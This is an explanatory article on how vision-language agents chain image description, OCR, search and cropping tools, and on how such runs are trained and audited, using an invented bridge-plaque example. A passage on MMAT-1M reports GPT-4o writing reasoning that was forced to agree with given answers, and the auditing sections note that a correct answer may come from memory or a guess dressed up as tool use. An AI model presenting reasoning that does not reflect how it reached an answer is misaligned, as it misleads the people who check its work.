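# Chains of image description, OCR and search in vision-language agents: how they are built and audited

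## What a chain of visual tool calls is

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. It can answer many questions about a photograph directly from the pixels and what it learned in training. An agent is a model that runs in a loop and can call tools (separate programs such as a text reader, a search engine or a calculator) and read their results before it answers. When the result of one call feeds into the next, the calls form a chain.

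A tool call is one request from the model to a tool, consisting of the tool's name and its arguments. For example, the cropping tool in *OpenSearch-VL* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) takes an image's label and four whole numbers that give a region's left coordinate, top coordinate, width and height. The tool result, which papers often call an "observation", is whatever the tool returns, and it may be text, numbers, coordinates or another image. A run, called a "trajectory" or "rollout" in the papers, is the whole sequence of calls, results and model text from question to answer. The record is the log of a run that other people can use to check it.

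The model writes a request in an agreed format. Ordinary software outside the model then extracts the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input for the next turn.

### The loop of thinking, calling and reading

In Chen and colleagues' scheme, the model starts each turn by writing out its reasoning, then either calls a tool or gives the final answer. The result of a call joins the history, and the next turn starts from the question and all earlier reasoning, calls and results. Images stay in the history too, so the model can compare a crop with a sharpened version of it two turns later.

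One published run started with a photo of a cable-stayed bridge behind a road sign and the question of when the bridge opened. The model noted Scottish place names on the sign and requested a crop of it. An image search then identified the bridge as the Kessock Bridge near Inverness, a text search returned pages dating its opening to 6 August 1982, and the model answered 1982.

Runs vary a good deal in length. *ToolVQA* (Yin, Lei and Liu, 2025) presents roughly 23,000 questions about pictures, with solutions that average 2.78 steps. The example runs on which Chen and colleagues trained their agent average 6.3 turns of tool use. At each turn, the model must choose whether to call a tool, which one to call, and how to use the result in its subsequent reasoning (Yan, Tong and colleagues, *Act Wisely*, 2026).

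A short notation covers all of this. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, write I for the image, Q for the question, T1 to Tn for the calls, O1 to On for the results and Y for the final answer. The dependencies are as follows:

- Each call Ti depends on I, on Q, and on all calls and results before step i.
- Each result Oi depends on the call Ti, and on the image if the call passes the image to the tool.
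- The answer Y depends on I, on Q, and on all the calls and all the results.

The last line causes most of the trouble in auditing. Because Y depends directly on I and Q, a model can reach its answer without using any tool result, even when it makes many calls. Y also depends on the calls as well as their results, so zooming in might make the model more confident in a guess it already had, whatever the enlarged picture shows. Wang and colleagues call this second route an action-induced shortcut.

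### Why agents use tools

Small detail is the most obvious reason. Models often work from a reduced copy of a picture. Chen and colleagues, for example, capped images in the first stage of training at 262,144 pixels, roughly 512 by 512. A 12-megapixel phone photo has about 46 times as many. At the reduced size, a plaque that spans a twentieth of the picture's width is about 25 pixels wide, too small for its inscription to be read. A crop from the full-size file uses the whole pixel allowance for the plaque. Blur and slant cause similar problems, so the same toolkit includes tools that first sharpen, enlarge and straighten an image.

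A rough impression of a sign is enough to answer many questions, but others need the exact text, because a date with one wrong digit is useless. Chen and colleagues give their agent standing instructions to treat text from the reading tool as ground truth and not to fall back on visual guessing.

Some facts are not in the picture at any resolution. A photograph of a bridge, for example, doesn't show its engineer's date of birth. The model may have learned such facts in training, but that is unlikely for obscure people and places, and even less likely for recent events.

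*OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight models on 22 sets of test questions, with and without a kit of nine tools. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 60.3 without tools and 70.2 with them, but the gain varied with the kind of question. On V\*, a test of fine visual detail, Astra already scored 93.7 without tools and rose to 97.4 with them. On MMSearch-Plus, where the answers require outside information, it rose from 28.0 to 53.7. Longer reasoning helped another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, less than tools did. Luna rose only from 44.3 to 48.0 between the lowest and highest reasoning effort, but reached 56.5 with tools at medium effort.

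Access to tools does not always improve accuracy. When Yin and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4o their tools in 2025, its accuracy fell from 38.3% to 35.0%, and they counted 1,804 tool errors and 2,003 tool calls. Yan and colleagues say that many open-source agents call tools whenever they have them, even for questions they could answer directly.

### What each tool returns and leaves out

An image-description tool takes a picture and returns a few sentences about it. In ToolVQA the tool is a language model (ChatGPT-4o) that receives only the image, so it cannot tailor the description to the question. Yin and colleagues give an example with a can of soda and the question of where to buy it. The description includes the brand and flavour, which are useful, but also the colours of the can, a tiled mural in the background and a guess that the surface is "possibly a metal table". The description can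 also leave out things that are in the picture, so if it doesn't mention a plaque, for example, that is only weak evidence that the picture has none.

Description is nonetheless the most frequent call in the data of *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which reworked the ToolVQA questions and counted 12,594 description calls out of 40,491. That share probably overstates how much agents need the tool, since Yin and colleagues fixed the first call as either a description or a text reading when they generated the questions. Descriptions mattered more when the central model could not see. *MM-REACT* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) connected vision tools to a text-only version of ChatGPT, which received a picture's file path and depended on the tools' text for its contents. The paper lists this conversion of pictures into words among the system's limitations. The toolkits of Chen and colleagues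 and of Zhou and colleagues have no description tool, presumably because their models see the picture directly.

Optical character recognition (OCR) takes an image and returns the text in it. The simplest version returns a single string. The OCR tool of Chen and colleagues also labels blocks as titles, body text or footnotes and puts them in reading order. A bare string omits where the words are in the scene and what they are attached to, so an engineer's name and the name of a shop across the road can end up side by side. It also omits how certain the reading is. The software of Zhou and colleagues stores a position and a confidence score for each piece of text, but outside the transcript that the model reads, so the model gets only the string.

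Search comes in two forms. Text search takes only a written query, so the agent must first put anything visual into words. It usually returns another model's summary of some web pages. In OpenSearch-VL, the tool fetches the top pages (five by default), and a language model condenses each one into two to four sentences, which the agent receives with the page's title and address. Zhou and colleagues take the top ten results and return one summary of three to five sentences with references to the sources. The agent doesn't see the rest of each page, including any passage that would have shown that the page is about somebody else, so an auditor who opens the page may be looking at evidence the agent never had. Image search takes a picture and returns visually similar images, names of likely subjects and links. It is good for identifying something but poor for finding facts about it, and Chen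 and colleagues instruct their agent to follow every image search with a text search.

The remaining tools need less explanation:

- Crop-and-zoom cuts out a region of the image and returns it enlarged, without its surroundings. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, as Su, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVista*, recount, already cropped, zoomed and rotated users' pictures in the course of their reasoning.
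- Object location takes an image and the name of an object and returns coordinates, sometimes with a copy of the image that has the object marked.
- Counting returns a number. In ToolVQA it comes without any indication of which objects the tool counted.
- A calculator takes an expression and returns its value. Whether these were the right numbers to combine is outside its job.

### The running example

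The following run, bridge and engineer are invented. The image I is a photo of a bridge with a plaque on it. The question Q is how old the engineer named on the plaque was when the bridge opened.

| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1: ImageDescription, on the photo | O1: "a stone bridge with a plaque" |
| 2 | T2: OCR, on the photo | O2: "R. VENN, ENGINEER. OPENED 9 MAY 1839" |
| 3 | T3: Search, "R. Venn civil engineer date of birth" | O3: "R. Venn, civil engineer, born 2 March 1801" |
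| 4 | T4: Calculator, 1839 − 1801 | O4: 38 |

The answer Y is "R. Venn was 38 when the bridge opened." It contains one claim. A claim is one statement in the final answer, usually one sentence. The answer is correct partly because Venn's birthday was in March and the bridge opened in May. If his birthday had been in June, the calculator would still have returned 38, but the correct age would have been 37.

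### What the answer 38 leaves open

Someone who wants to check this run could be after at least four different things.

*Step correctness* means that a call was the right one, had the right arguments and returned what the task needed. Step 2 is correct if OCR was a sensible call at that point and the plaque has those words on it.

A result *supports* a claim if a reader who had the result would be justified in accepting the claim. O2 supports the claim that the bridge opened on 9 May 1839, but the reader needs both O2 and O3 to accept a claim about Venn's age.

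An answer *relies* on a result if changing the result would change the answer or the model's confidence in it. If somebody replaces 1801 with 1811 in O3 and lets the run continue, an answer that relies on O3 should change to 28.

A tool was *necessary* if the model could not have answered correctly without it. If the model can read the plaque in the photo unaided, OCR was unnecessary, even if its result was accurate.

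A correct final answer doesn't resolve any of these questions, including whether each step was right. For example, OCR could misread the plaque as 1889, and the search could find a nephew, also an engineer named R. Venn, born in 1851. The calculator would then compute 1889 − 1851 and return 38, the correct answer. The run would pass a check of its final answer even though two steps had failed.

A true claim can also lack support, as when the search returns nothing about Venn and the model writes 38 anyway. According to Yu and colleagues, a correct answer can come from proper use of the tools, the model's memory, a lucky guess, or an inference without grounds. The answer alone doesn't show which of these produced it. Even the original run is not fully supported, since nothing in O3 connects this R. Venn with this bridge.

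Even if every step is correct and the results support the claim, the model may have known Venn's age from training and settled on 38 before the first call. In that case, changing the birth year in O3 would leave the answer at 38. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their method, which checks the evidence cited for each sentence. The check can show that the evidence supports the sentence, but it does not prove that the model used the evidence internally.

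Reliance without support is also possible, as step 1 shows. "A stone bridge with a plaque" supports no claim in the answer, so T1 is a redundant call in the usual sense of the term. But the word "plaque" may have prompted the OCR call. If the description had left it out, the model might never have read the inscription, and the answer might have been different.

A single run cannot show whether a tool was necessary, because that depends on what the same model would have done without it. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) frames the issue as whether access to tools expands what agents can solve. If a model answers 38 both with and without the search tool, it did not need the search, even if it took the birth date directly from O3 in the run with the tool.

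## How an agent chooses the next tool

One call *depends* on another if its arguments use the other's result. In the bridge run, the search (T3) depends on the text reading (T2) because its query contains the name "R. Venn", which comes from the OCR result. The subtraction (T4) depends on both, since 1839 came from the plaque and 1801 from the search. The text reading depends on no other call because its only argument is the original photo, though the description in T1 may have prompted it.

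This relation is narrower than the one in Wang and colleagues' notation, where each call depends on the whole history of the run. It limits the order of the calls. An agent could run T1 and T2 in either order, or at the same time, but it can't write the query for T3 until it knows the engineer's name.

Some systems write the whole chain as a program before any tool runs. Others choose one tool call at a time, guided by written instructions or by training on example runs.

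### A program written in advance

*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, a system that turns an instruction into a short program. GPT-3, a language model that could not process images, received the instruction along with a few sample instructions and their matching programs, and wrote the new program in a Python-like notation. The program called modules such as existing vision models and image-processing functions. Ordinary software ran it on the picture and collected the intermediate results into a "visual rationale" that a person could inspect.

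VisProg needed no task-specific training. Gupta and Kembhavi tested it on four tasks: answering multi-part questions about a picture, reasoning about pairs of pictures, tagging objects using factual knowledge, and editing pictures on request. The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) credits VisProg with starting this approach. ViperGPT (2023) also had a language model write Python code, which Yang and colleagues describe as answering a query in a single round.

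For the bridge question, such a program might look like this:

```
text  = OCR(photo)
birth = Search(engineer(text) + " civil engineer date of birth")
age   = Calculate(year_opened(text) - year(birth))
```

The dependencies are visible before anything runs, because both later lines use the variable `text`. The weakness is that the planner chooses every step before the plaque is read. If the inscription is "VENN & SONS", the second line still runs with whatever name the helper function extracts. A program can include branches for such cases, but only for those its writer foresaw.

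Code remains useful for parts of a chain. *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* describes Visual Sketchpad, in which a model writes Python to draw auxiliary lines on a geometry problem. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) lists Thyme among the methods that write programs. Thyme crops and rotates images and adjusts their contrast.

### A prompted loop

MM-REACT, the 2023 system from Yang and colleagues, chose each call after reading the previous result. The procedure was as follows:

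1. The input to ChatGPT opened with a description of every vision tool (its name, its abilities, what it takes and what it returns) and a few example dialogues.
2. The user's picture entered as a file path.
3. ChatGPT wrote out its reasoning. If it needed a tool, it added a request with the watchword "Assistant," a question in plain English and the file path.
4. Software detected the watchword, used a regular expression (a text pattern) to extract the tool's name and the path, and ran the tool.
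5. The software converted the result to text. For located objects, it wrote each object's name with four coordinates, plus a sentence that explained the numbers.
6. ChatGPT then made another request or answered the user.

With the bridge photo, ChatGPT could read the inscription before writing a search query, and it could try another tool if OCR returned no text.

Because nothing needed training, Yang and colleagues could add an image-editing tool or replace ChatGPT with GPT-4, which solved a physics problem that ChatGPT had got wrong. But the tool descriptions had to fit within ChatGPT's limit of 4,096 tokens (word pieces), which limited the number of tools, and people had to write the instructions by hand. Yang and colleagues show that the system works only through demonstrations. They give no overall accuracy figures, which they attribute to a lack of suitable test sets.

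Later systems use stricter formats than a trigger word to call tools. In *Simple o3* (2025), the model writes a JSON command between an opening and a closing marker, and the software runs the command when the closing marker appears.

### Example runs for training

A policy is the rule, held in the model's parameters, that turns the history of a run into the next piece of output. To train one, developers first need example runs, which they mostly get from a stronger model.

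To build ToolVQA, Yin and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4o an image and ten tools, but no question. The tools describe a whole image or one region of it, read text, locate objects, draw boxes, search Google, calculate, plot, count items and generate images. The model picked a tool, wrote its arguments, and picked again as the chain grew. Yin and colleagues then based a question and an answer on the completed chain.

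Before each choice, software compared the chain so far with a small set of chains that people had built, and showed the model the closest ones. It measured closeness by the longest common subsequence, the longest list of steps that appears in both chains in the same order. For example, description–OCR–search and OCR–search–calculator share OCR–search, so they score two. Human raters judged 90.8% of answers correct with this matching, against 41.6% when the model always saw the same examples and 27.3% when it saw none.

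The finished collection contains 65,785 tool calls. Yin and colleagues set aside 2,550 questions for testing, and people re-annotated those questions. TRACER later added provenance labels that link sentences to tool results.

Geng, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *WebWatcher*, started from questions instead. Their agent has text search, image search, a page reader that summarises a page with a stated goal in mind, a code interpreter and OCR. GPT-4o produced the example runs, which then had to pass three filters:

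- The final answer had to match the reference.
- GPT-4o had to find every step consistent and justified.
- The run had to contain at least three tool calls.

About 8,000 runs remained after filtering. The last filter removes shortcuts, but it also leaves the model with no training examples in which one tool call was enough.

Chen and colleagues took more care to ensure that their questions needed a chain. To build OpenSearch-VL, they wrote questions that show a picture of one Wikipedia subject and ask about another, two to four links away. They replaced the names of the subjects in between with vague descriptions, so that a single search would not reveal the answer. They discarded any question that an open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, could answer without tools or with one image search. Without this filter, the trained model's average score on three test sets fell from 64.6 to 56.4.

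Claude Opus 4.6 then attempted each remaining question five times with real tools. One judge model (a language model that grades runs) removed wrong answers. Another removed runs with poor tool use, faulty logic or pointless repetition, which left 36,592. The agent learned to use the following tools:

| Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TextSearch | Query | Summaries of web pages |
| ImageSearch | Image, number of results | Similar images and related pages |
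| OCR | Image, options | Text blocks with layout labels |
| Crop | Image, coordinates | The selected region |
| Sharpen | Image, amount | Sharpened image |
| SuperResolution | Image, scale | Higher-resolution image |
| PerspectiveCorrect | Image | Image straightened to a front view |

The last four return images that later calls can take as arguments, so dependencies can run through pictures as well as text.

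Example runs can also contain reasoning that only looks sound. For *MMAT-1M*, Gao, Fu and colleagues gave GPT-4o questions with their answers and had it write the reasoning. Sometimes the reasoning did not lead to the given answer, and GPT-4o forced the two to agree. The researchers used a second pass to find such cases and add a correction, but a developer who checks only final answers would keep the flawed runs.

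### Imitation

In the imitation stage, which papers call supervised fine-tuning, the model receives an example run up to some point and is trained to produce the reasoning and tool call that come next. Chen and colleagues do not train the model to produce the tool results. Trained on the bridge run, the model would learn to write the query about Venn, but not to predict the web page that came back.

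In ToolVQA, Yin and colleagues trained LLaVA-7B, a small open model, by imitation. Before training, all 9,684 of its tool calls failed and it answered 1.2% of the test questions correctly. Afterwards, 617 of 4,311 calls failed and accuracy was 18.8%, about level with GPT-3.5-Turbo at 18.4%. The abstract says that the trained model also beat GPT-3.5-Turbo on five other test sets, but the results show that it did so on only four. On the fifth, TEMPLAMA, which tests facts that change over time, it scored 21.4 against GPT-3.5-Turbo's 33.7.

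The gains were uneven. In single-step tests by Yin and colleagues, the trained model chose the right tool 61.6% of the time but got the arguments right only 39.3% of the time. In a sample of 100 errors, the two main types were bad arguments, such as a search query without the essential word "age", and answers that took the wrong information from a result. A model can learn from repetition that search tends to follow OCR, but the arguments are harder because they depend on results it has never seen before.

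### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates many runs, and training adjusts it towards those that score higher. WebWatcher and OpenSearch-VL both use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several runs on the same question.

Geng and colleagues sample 16 runs per question and give each a reward:

R = 0.2 × format + 0.8 × accuracy

The format score is 1 if every call follows the required form and 0 otherwise. The accuracy score is a judge model's rating of the final answer, from 0 to 1. A run's advantage is its reward minus the average reward in its group. Suppose all 16 runs in a group have the right format and four give the correct answer. The correct runs get a reward of 1 and the others 0.2, so the average is 0.4 and the advantages are +0.6 and −0.2. Training makes the choices in the correct runs more likely and those in the other runs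 less likely. Because each run's advantage applies to all of its calls, training also reinforces any redundant call in a correct run.

Chen and colleagues' reward includes a judge's score for the quality of the search queries. If three tool calls in a row fail, their training ignores everything from the first of those failures onwards. It can still reinforce the earlier steps but never penalises them, so a good opening does not become less likely because a tool later failed.

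The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 53.7 on three test sets before training, 64.6 after imitation learning and 71.8 after reinforcement learning. Ordinary GRPO reached only 67.6, so the handling of broken runs accounts for more than half of the gain from reinforcement learning.

WebWatcher reports less encouraging results for reinforcement learning. A model trained without imitation first scored near zero for many training steps because badly formatted tool calls eliminated its reward. Starting with imitation gave a much higher initial score, but on two of the three test sets the score then fluctuated without clearly rising.

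### What the scores can and cannot compare

The larger WebWatcher model scored 27.0 on BrowseComp-VL, a set of long search questions that Geng and colleagues built, while OmniSearch, an earlier agent based on GPT-4o, scored 16.3. The same WebWatcher model scored 58.7 on LiveVQA, 55.3 on MMSearch and 13.6 on the picture questions of Humanity's Last Exam (the paper's text gives 18.2, but its table and a later analysis give 13.6). On SimpleVQA, which depends more on perception, it scored 59.0, below OmniSearch's 63.0.

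The three sizes of OpenSearch-VL averaged 56.6, 61.6 and 63.7 across seven test sets. The same models with tools but without the training averaged 42.0, 47.8 and 48.0.

Such figures are a poor basis for ranking agents from different papers because they depend too much on the set-up around the model. Qwen3-VL-8B, without any of this training, scored 37.4 on MMSearch with Chen and colleagues' tools but 61.7 in the tests of *DeepVoyager-VL* (2026), another search agent. The tools, turn limits and judge models all differ between papers, so the gain from training within one paper is better evidence.

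### All tool results in one turn

Calling tools in a loop takes time because the model has to wait at every call. Gao and colleagues' collection of about a million question–answer pairs comes in a multi-turn format and a faster one-turn format. The one-turn format puts the results of image description, object location, OCR and face detection into the input along with the question. The model then writes its reasoning and answer in a single response.

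The one-turn format leaves out search results. In the bridge example, the model would start with the description and the inscription but couldn't look up Venn. The format suits tools that need only the picture, but not calls that depend on another call's result.

The multi-turn format had a larger advantage over the one-turn format on questions that need search. On eight test sets that mostly don't need outside information, the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 model averaged 60.7 before training, 62.4 with the one-turn format and 63.4 with the multi-turn format. On Dyn-VQA, where questions need search, the one-turn format scored 36.6 and the multi-turn format 44.0. The one-turn format was slightly better on OCRBench, a test of text reading.

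*VisualToolAgent (VisTA)* (2025) also chooses the tools before running any of them, but trains a separate model to do so. This selector takes the question and image as input and picks a sequence of tools. Each tool runs on the original image, so here too no tool can use another's result. A second model, which stays fixed during training, then answers with all the results in its input.

### Reasons from a fixed list

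Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Based Structured Reasoning*, keep the loop but remove the free-form reasoning before each call. Their agent has image search, text search and cropping, and its model must pick one of six prewritten reasons:

- search by image, because the subject is unknown
- look up a specific fact by text search
- zoom in on part of the image
- answer from the evidence gathered so far
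- answer from the image
- answer from general knowledge

The model scores each reason by how probable its wording is after the current history. For a reason r with n tokens, the score is the average log-probability of its tokens:

S(r) = (1/n) × Σ log p(token | history, earlier tokens of r)

The average matters because a plain sum would favour short reasons. Suppose one reason has 10 tokens and a sum of −12, and another has 20 tokens and a sum of −18. The first has the better sum, but the averages are −1.2 and −0.9, so the second scores higher. The system turns the scores into probabilities in proportion to exp(S/τ), where τ is a temperature that sets how strongly the choice favours the highest score. With τ = 1 and only these two reasons, it would pick the second about 57% of the time. It then inserts the full text of the chosen reason, and the model writes the call and its arguments as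 usual.

The wording of all six reasons is known in advance, so the model can score them in parallel instead of writing one token after another. With GRPO training, reasoning time fell from 0.90 to 0.06 seconds per turn in a 4-billion-parameter model, and average success on seven test sets rose from 58.7% to 61.4%. Two other reinforcement learning methods also gave a speed gain, but success fell by one or two points.

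Giving the agent a choice of reasons improved its success rate. When the only reason available was the generic "I am a helpful assistant," the agent succeeded 37.2% of the time. Offering two reasons, one for answering and one for calling a tool, raised that rate by 17 points. In the full version, the agent's type of action matched the reason it chose in 99.9% of turns.

### When something newly seen decides the next call

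In many chains, the agent uses the picture only at the start, to identify the subject, and then searches through text. *DeepVoyager-VL* calls a chain "vision in the loop" if it meets two conditions.

The first requirement is that the agent obtain a visual result at one turn that supplies a value needed for an action at a later turn. The later action must depend on the earlier call, and the value must be information the agent had not seen before that call.

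The second requirement is that the retrieved pictures narrow the possible answers to one. Let A(R, E) be the set of answers consistent with the question, the user's own picture, the retrieved pictures R and all other evidence E. A(R, E) must contain exactly one answer, while A(∅, E), the set without the retrieved pictures, must contain more than one.

On a generous reading, the bridge run meets the condition about order, since the agent reads the plaque during the run and needs the name for its search. It fails the condition about the answer because the plaque is in the user's own photo and the agent retrieved no other pictures. R is therefore empty, and removing it leaves the set of answers unchanged. That set cannot contain both exactly one answer and more than one, as the condition requires.

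A small change would make the example qualify. Suppose the user's photo shows the bridge from too far away to read the plaque, so the agent finds a closer photo online, reads "R. VENN" on it, and searches for Venn's date of birth. The retrieved photo then determines a later query. The condition about the answer also holds, as long as nothing else in E names the engineer and gives the opening date. If a web page in E gives both, the chain again does not qualify, even if the agent took them from the photo.

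The definition therefore describes the evidence the answer needs, which may differ from the evidence the model used. It also holds E fixed when it removes the pictures, even though the agent might never have found the page about Venn without the closer photo.

*DeepVoyager-VL* uses the definition to construct training questions, and trains by imitation alone. Its agent's searches return only the addresses and captions of pictures, so the agent has to load a picture before it can look at it. Training on 20,000 runs from three other collections raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average on three hard search tests from 19.2 to 40.6, and adding 7,000 vision-in-the-loop runs raised it to 46.0. But the added runs also made the training set about a third larger, and no model was trained on 7,000 more ordinary runs for comparison, so the results don't show how much of the second gain came from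 the new kind of question.

### Flexibility, cost and legibility

A loop is the most flexible of these designs, because the agent can change its plan after any result. Zhu and colleagues' agent keeps most of that flexibility, since it writes its own queries and crop coordinates, but a new kind of move would presumably have to be added to the list. New tools are easiest to add to a prompted loop, where a description is enough. A model trained on a fixed toolkit can sometimes use new tools too. In one example from Gao and colleagues, such a model followed an instruction to use a celebrity-recognition tool that was not part of its training.

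MM-REACT cost nothing to train. Chen and colleagues used 256 GPUs for about two days to train their smallest model by imitation, and 64 GPUs for ten days for reinforcement learning. Such specialised training may not be worth its cost for the strongest general models. In *DeepVoyager-VL*, GPT-5.5 averaged 67.2 on ten test sets when it was simply given the tools, while the best specially trained model, which is far cheaper to run, averaged 58.6. However, OpenAI had presumably already trained GPT-5.5 to use tools.

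A loop needs at least one round of model output per tool call when the agent is in use. Zhu and colleagues used fixed reasons to cut the model's total time per question from 5.5 to 2.5 seconds, excluding tool time.

A program is the easiest plan for an outsider to read because all of it exists before the first tool runs. In a loop, the agent chooses one call at a time, so the outsider has to reconstruct the plan from the record. Free-form reasoning helps if it is accurate, but Gao and colleagues found forced explanations, which are a reason for caution. A fixed list makes runs easy to count and compare. It also labels whether an answer is meant to come from evidence, the image or general knowledge, but doesn't prove that it did.

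Dependencies are also harder to establish in a loop. In the program above, the query has to use the OCR result because the code passes it on. In a loop, an auditor would infer that the search depends on the OCR result because "R. Venn" appears first in O2 and then in T3. With MM-REACT that inference is fairly safe, since ChatGPT could not see the plaque. But a vision-language model could have read the name directly from the photo, and the record would look the same.

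## What passes between steps and how mistakes travel

A step can pass on its result as an image or as text, such as a caption (a short description of a picture), OCR output or coordinates. In the bridge run, all four results are text. Given the string "OPENED 9 MAY 1839", the agent can use the year in a search query or a sum, but it needs the photo to check whether the 3 on the plaque was really an 8.

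### Text, file names and pixels

Most vision-language agents keep the user's photo in their input and add text results after it. They differ more in how they handle images that appear during the run. *WeAgent-MMSearch* (2026), a search agent, saves each image that a tool returns under a fixed file name and attaches it to the model's next turn. When the agent searches with an image, the software attaches up to five thumbnails of the matches. The image search in *LiteSearch-VL* (2026) returns only titles and sources. Its model might get the page title "Venn's bridge", but it can't compare the bridge on that page with the one in the photo.

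An image's file path alone passes on even less information, and ChatGPT in MM-REACT had only the path. *SCAD* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, sends the model both the image and its path, because the model needs the pixels to see the image and the path to pass it to a search tool.

Coordinates pass between steps as text, and they are useful only with the image they were measured on. If one tool locates a plaque on a reduced copy of an image and another crops the full-size file, the crop will miss the plaque unless software rescales the coordinates.

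Text is useful because it takes up little of the model's input, almost any tool accepts it, and an auditor can search a record for it. An auditor can recheck an image only if the record stores it.

### What an early caption cannot contain

Suppose a tool captions an image before anyone has asked a question about it. Two photos with different answers to the question can then get the same caption. For example, "A stone bridge with a plaque" fits both a bridge that opened in 1839 and one that opened in 1889. A model that receives only the caption and the question cannot determine which bridge is in the photo, however well it reasons. A longer caption leaves fewer such pairs, but the tool still has to choose details without the question to guide the choice. If the tool receives the question first, one sentence with the engineer's name and the opening date is enough.

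*VisSearch-Bench* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, November 2026) directly compared hand-offs between steps. Its 204 questions require an agent to find and compare pictures on the web, for example to pick out every work in a catalogue that meets some visual condition. The agent always saw the images that came with the question. In the "text only" setting, it could also search the web and read pages. In the "captions" setting, it could search for images too, but a separate call to the same vision model replaced each image found with a general description. In the "images" setting, it saw the images themselves and could crop them. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered completely correctly.

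| Model | No tools | Text only | Captions | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.98 | 5.88 | 6.37 | 7.35 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 1.96 | 8.33 | 14.71 | 15.69 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.96 | 12.25 | 19.12 | 22.55 |

Captions came fairly close to images, with two fewer correct answers for each Qwen model and seven fewer for DeepSeek. But more answers changed than these totals show. Across the three models, switching from images to captions lost 38 correct answers and gained 27. Wu and colleagues suggest that general captions omit details needed to compare pictures, but may also spare the model some work in organising them. Chance probably explains some of the changes, since each system tried each question once. The cropping tool may also explain some of the advantage of images.

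### A description that the reader can send back

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SeeingEye*, split the work between two models. The "translator", a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-VL), looks at the picture. The "reasoner", a text-only model with 8 billion parameters (Qwen3), works from the translator's description and can ask for a better one. The procedure is as follows:

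1. The translator receives the image and the question and starts a description. It can call tools such as OCR and cropping, and it revises the description after each result.
2. It stops when it rates the description as sufficient, or after three steps.
3. The reasoner reads the question and the description. It can also run code or search for information.
4. If the reasoner is confident enough, it answers. Otherwise it can write down what visual information is missing, and the translator starts again with that request. In the third round, the reasoner has to answer.

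One example question is about an animal on a poster outside a church. The first description mentions only a church building. The translator then divides the picture into a four-by-four grid, selects the area with the poster and describes it. This new description mentions a person holding a dove, and the reasoner answers without requesting more information.

Zhang and colleagues call the description a "structured intermediate representation" and say the reasoner can request changes to specific fields. Their published format has only three fields: one long description of everything visible, a confidence rating (low, mid or high) and the reasoner's feedback, so most of the structure is in the exchange between the models. The format also has no field for where a detail came from, so an auditor would need the translator's tool calls to trace the dove back to the poster.

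SeeingEye scored 60.78% on MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions with pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a single model about three times the size of SeeingEye's two models combined, scored 51.56%, and GPT-4o-mini scored 55.00%. But when Zhang and colleagues took the best of three runs for the 32B model, it reached 60.67% at about the same cost per question. On MIA-Bench, which tests whether models follow detailed instructions about pictures, SeeingEye scored 84.1%, behind the 32B model's 89.6% and GPT-4o-mini's 91.4%.

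A better test of the hand-off keeps the reasoner the same. When Qwen3-8B called a Qwen2.5-VL model as an ordinary tool in another agent framework, it scored 50.67% on MMMU, ten points below SeeingEye. This suggests SeeingEye's exchange helps, although the frameworks may differ in other ways.

The evidence on repeated feedback is less clear. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the test, Zhang and colleagues report scores of 34.21% with one round, 36.84% with two and 44.62% with three. They label these scores as coming from the "vision" part of the test, but their main results give 33.33% for that part and 44.62% for the standard part. If the comparison mixes the two parts, the benefit of the third round could be much smaller than it looks.

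### Text that crowds out the picture

An agent can also lose track of an image that stays in its input. It adds reasoning at every turn, so after a long run most of the history may be its own text. *Buried in Textual Debt* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines "textual debt" as old reasoning that adds little evidence but competes with the image for the model's attention. The problem is worse if the early reasoning was wrong, because later reasoning can build on it.

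Their method, SPARE, prunes the model's past reasoning but keeps every tool call, tool result and image. Pruning starts only when the model calls an internal tool to summarise the task so far. Software then runs the past reasoning through the model twice, with and without the summary, and compares the model's predictions at each token:

d = Σ p(u) × [log p(u) − log q(u)]

Here p(u) and q(u) are the probabilities of token u without and with the summary, respectively. The sum covers the 20 tokens that are most likely without the summary. The software rescales the scores to between 0 and 1. If at least two tokens in a passage score above 0.2, the software replaces the passage with a short note of the visual evidence, such as the text the model read or the location of a crop. Otherwise it deletes the passage.

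Huang and colleagues take a low score to mean that the summary already covers the passage. A low score might also mean that the summary omits the passage's subject, since that too could leave the predictions unchanged. The case for SPARE therefore depends more on its results than on the meaning of the score.

In those results, accuracy improved for only one of the three models, though the other two lost little. On average over five sets of visual tool tasks, Qwen3-VL-30B's accuracy rose from 44.30% to 49.19% while SPARE removed 63.70% of its reasoning tokens. Qwen3-VL-8B fell slightly, from 54.27% to 53.47%, with 37.89% of its tokens removed. Nemotron-Nano-VL-8B was almost unchanged, moving from 30.10% to 29.97% with 64.58% removed.

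Deleting all past reasoning was worse for every model, and Qwen3-VL-30B fell to 35.22%. On three of the task sets, with results pooled across the models, keeping the full history scored 48.81%. Removing about half the reasoning at random scored 42.64%, while SPARE removed 57.81% of it and scored 50.34%. Old reasoning evidently contains information the model needs, so shortening the history is not enough by itself.

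### One misread digit in the bridge run

Suppose OCR misreads the date on the plaque as 1889. The search query contains only Venn's name and profession, so the search still finds that he was born in 1801. The calculator correctly computes 1889 − 1801 = 88. The agent answers that Venn was 88 when the bridge opened, which is 50 years too high, although only the OCR step returned anything false.

The calculator could not have exposed this error because its result depends only on its arguments, and 1889 − 1801 is a valid subtraction. The search could have exposed it if the result had included Venn's date of death. If he had died in 1862, for example, the bridge would have opened 27 years after its engineer's death. But the result in this run gives only a birth date, and an age of 88 might prompt a second look but isn't a contradiction. If OCR had read 1838, the answer would have been 37, which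 would have seemed plausible.

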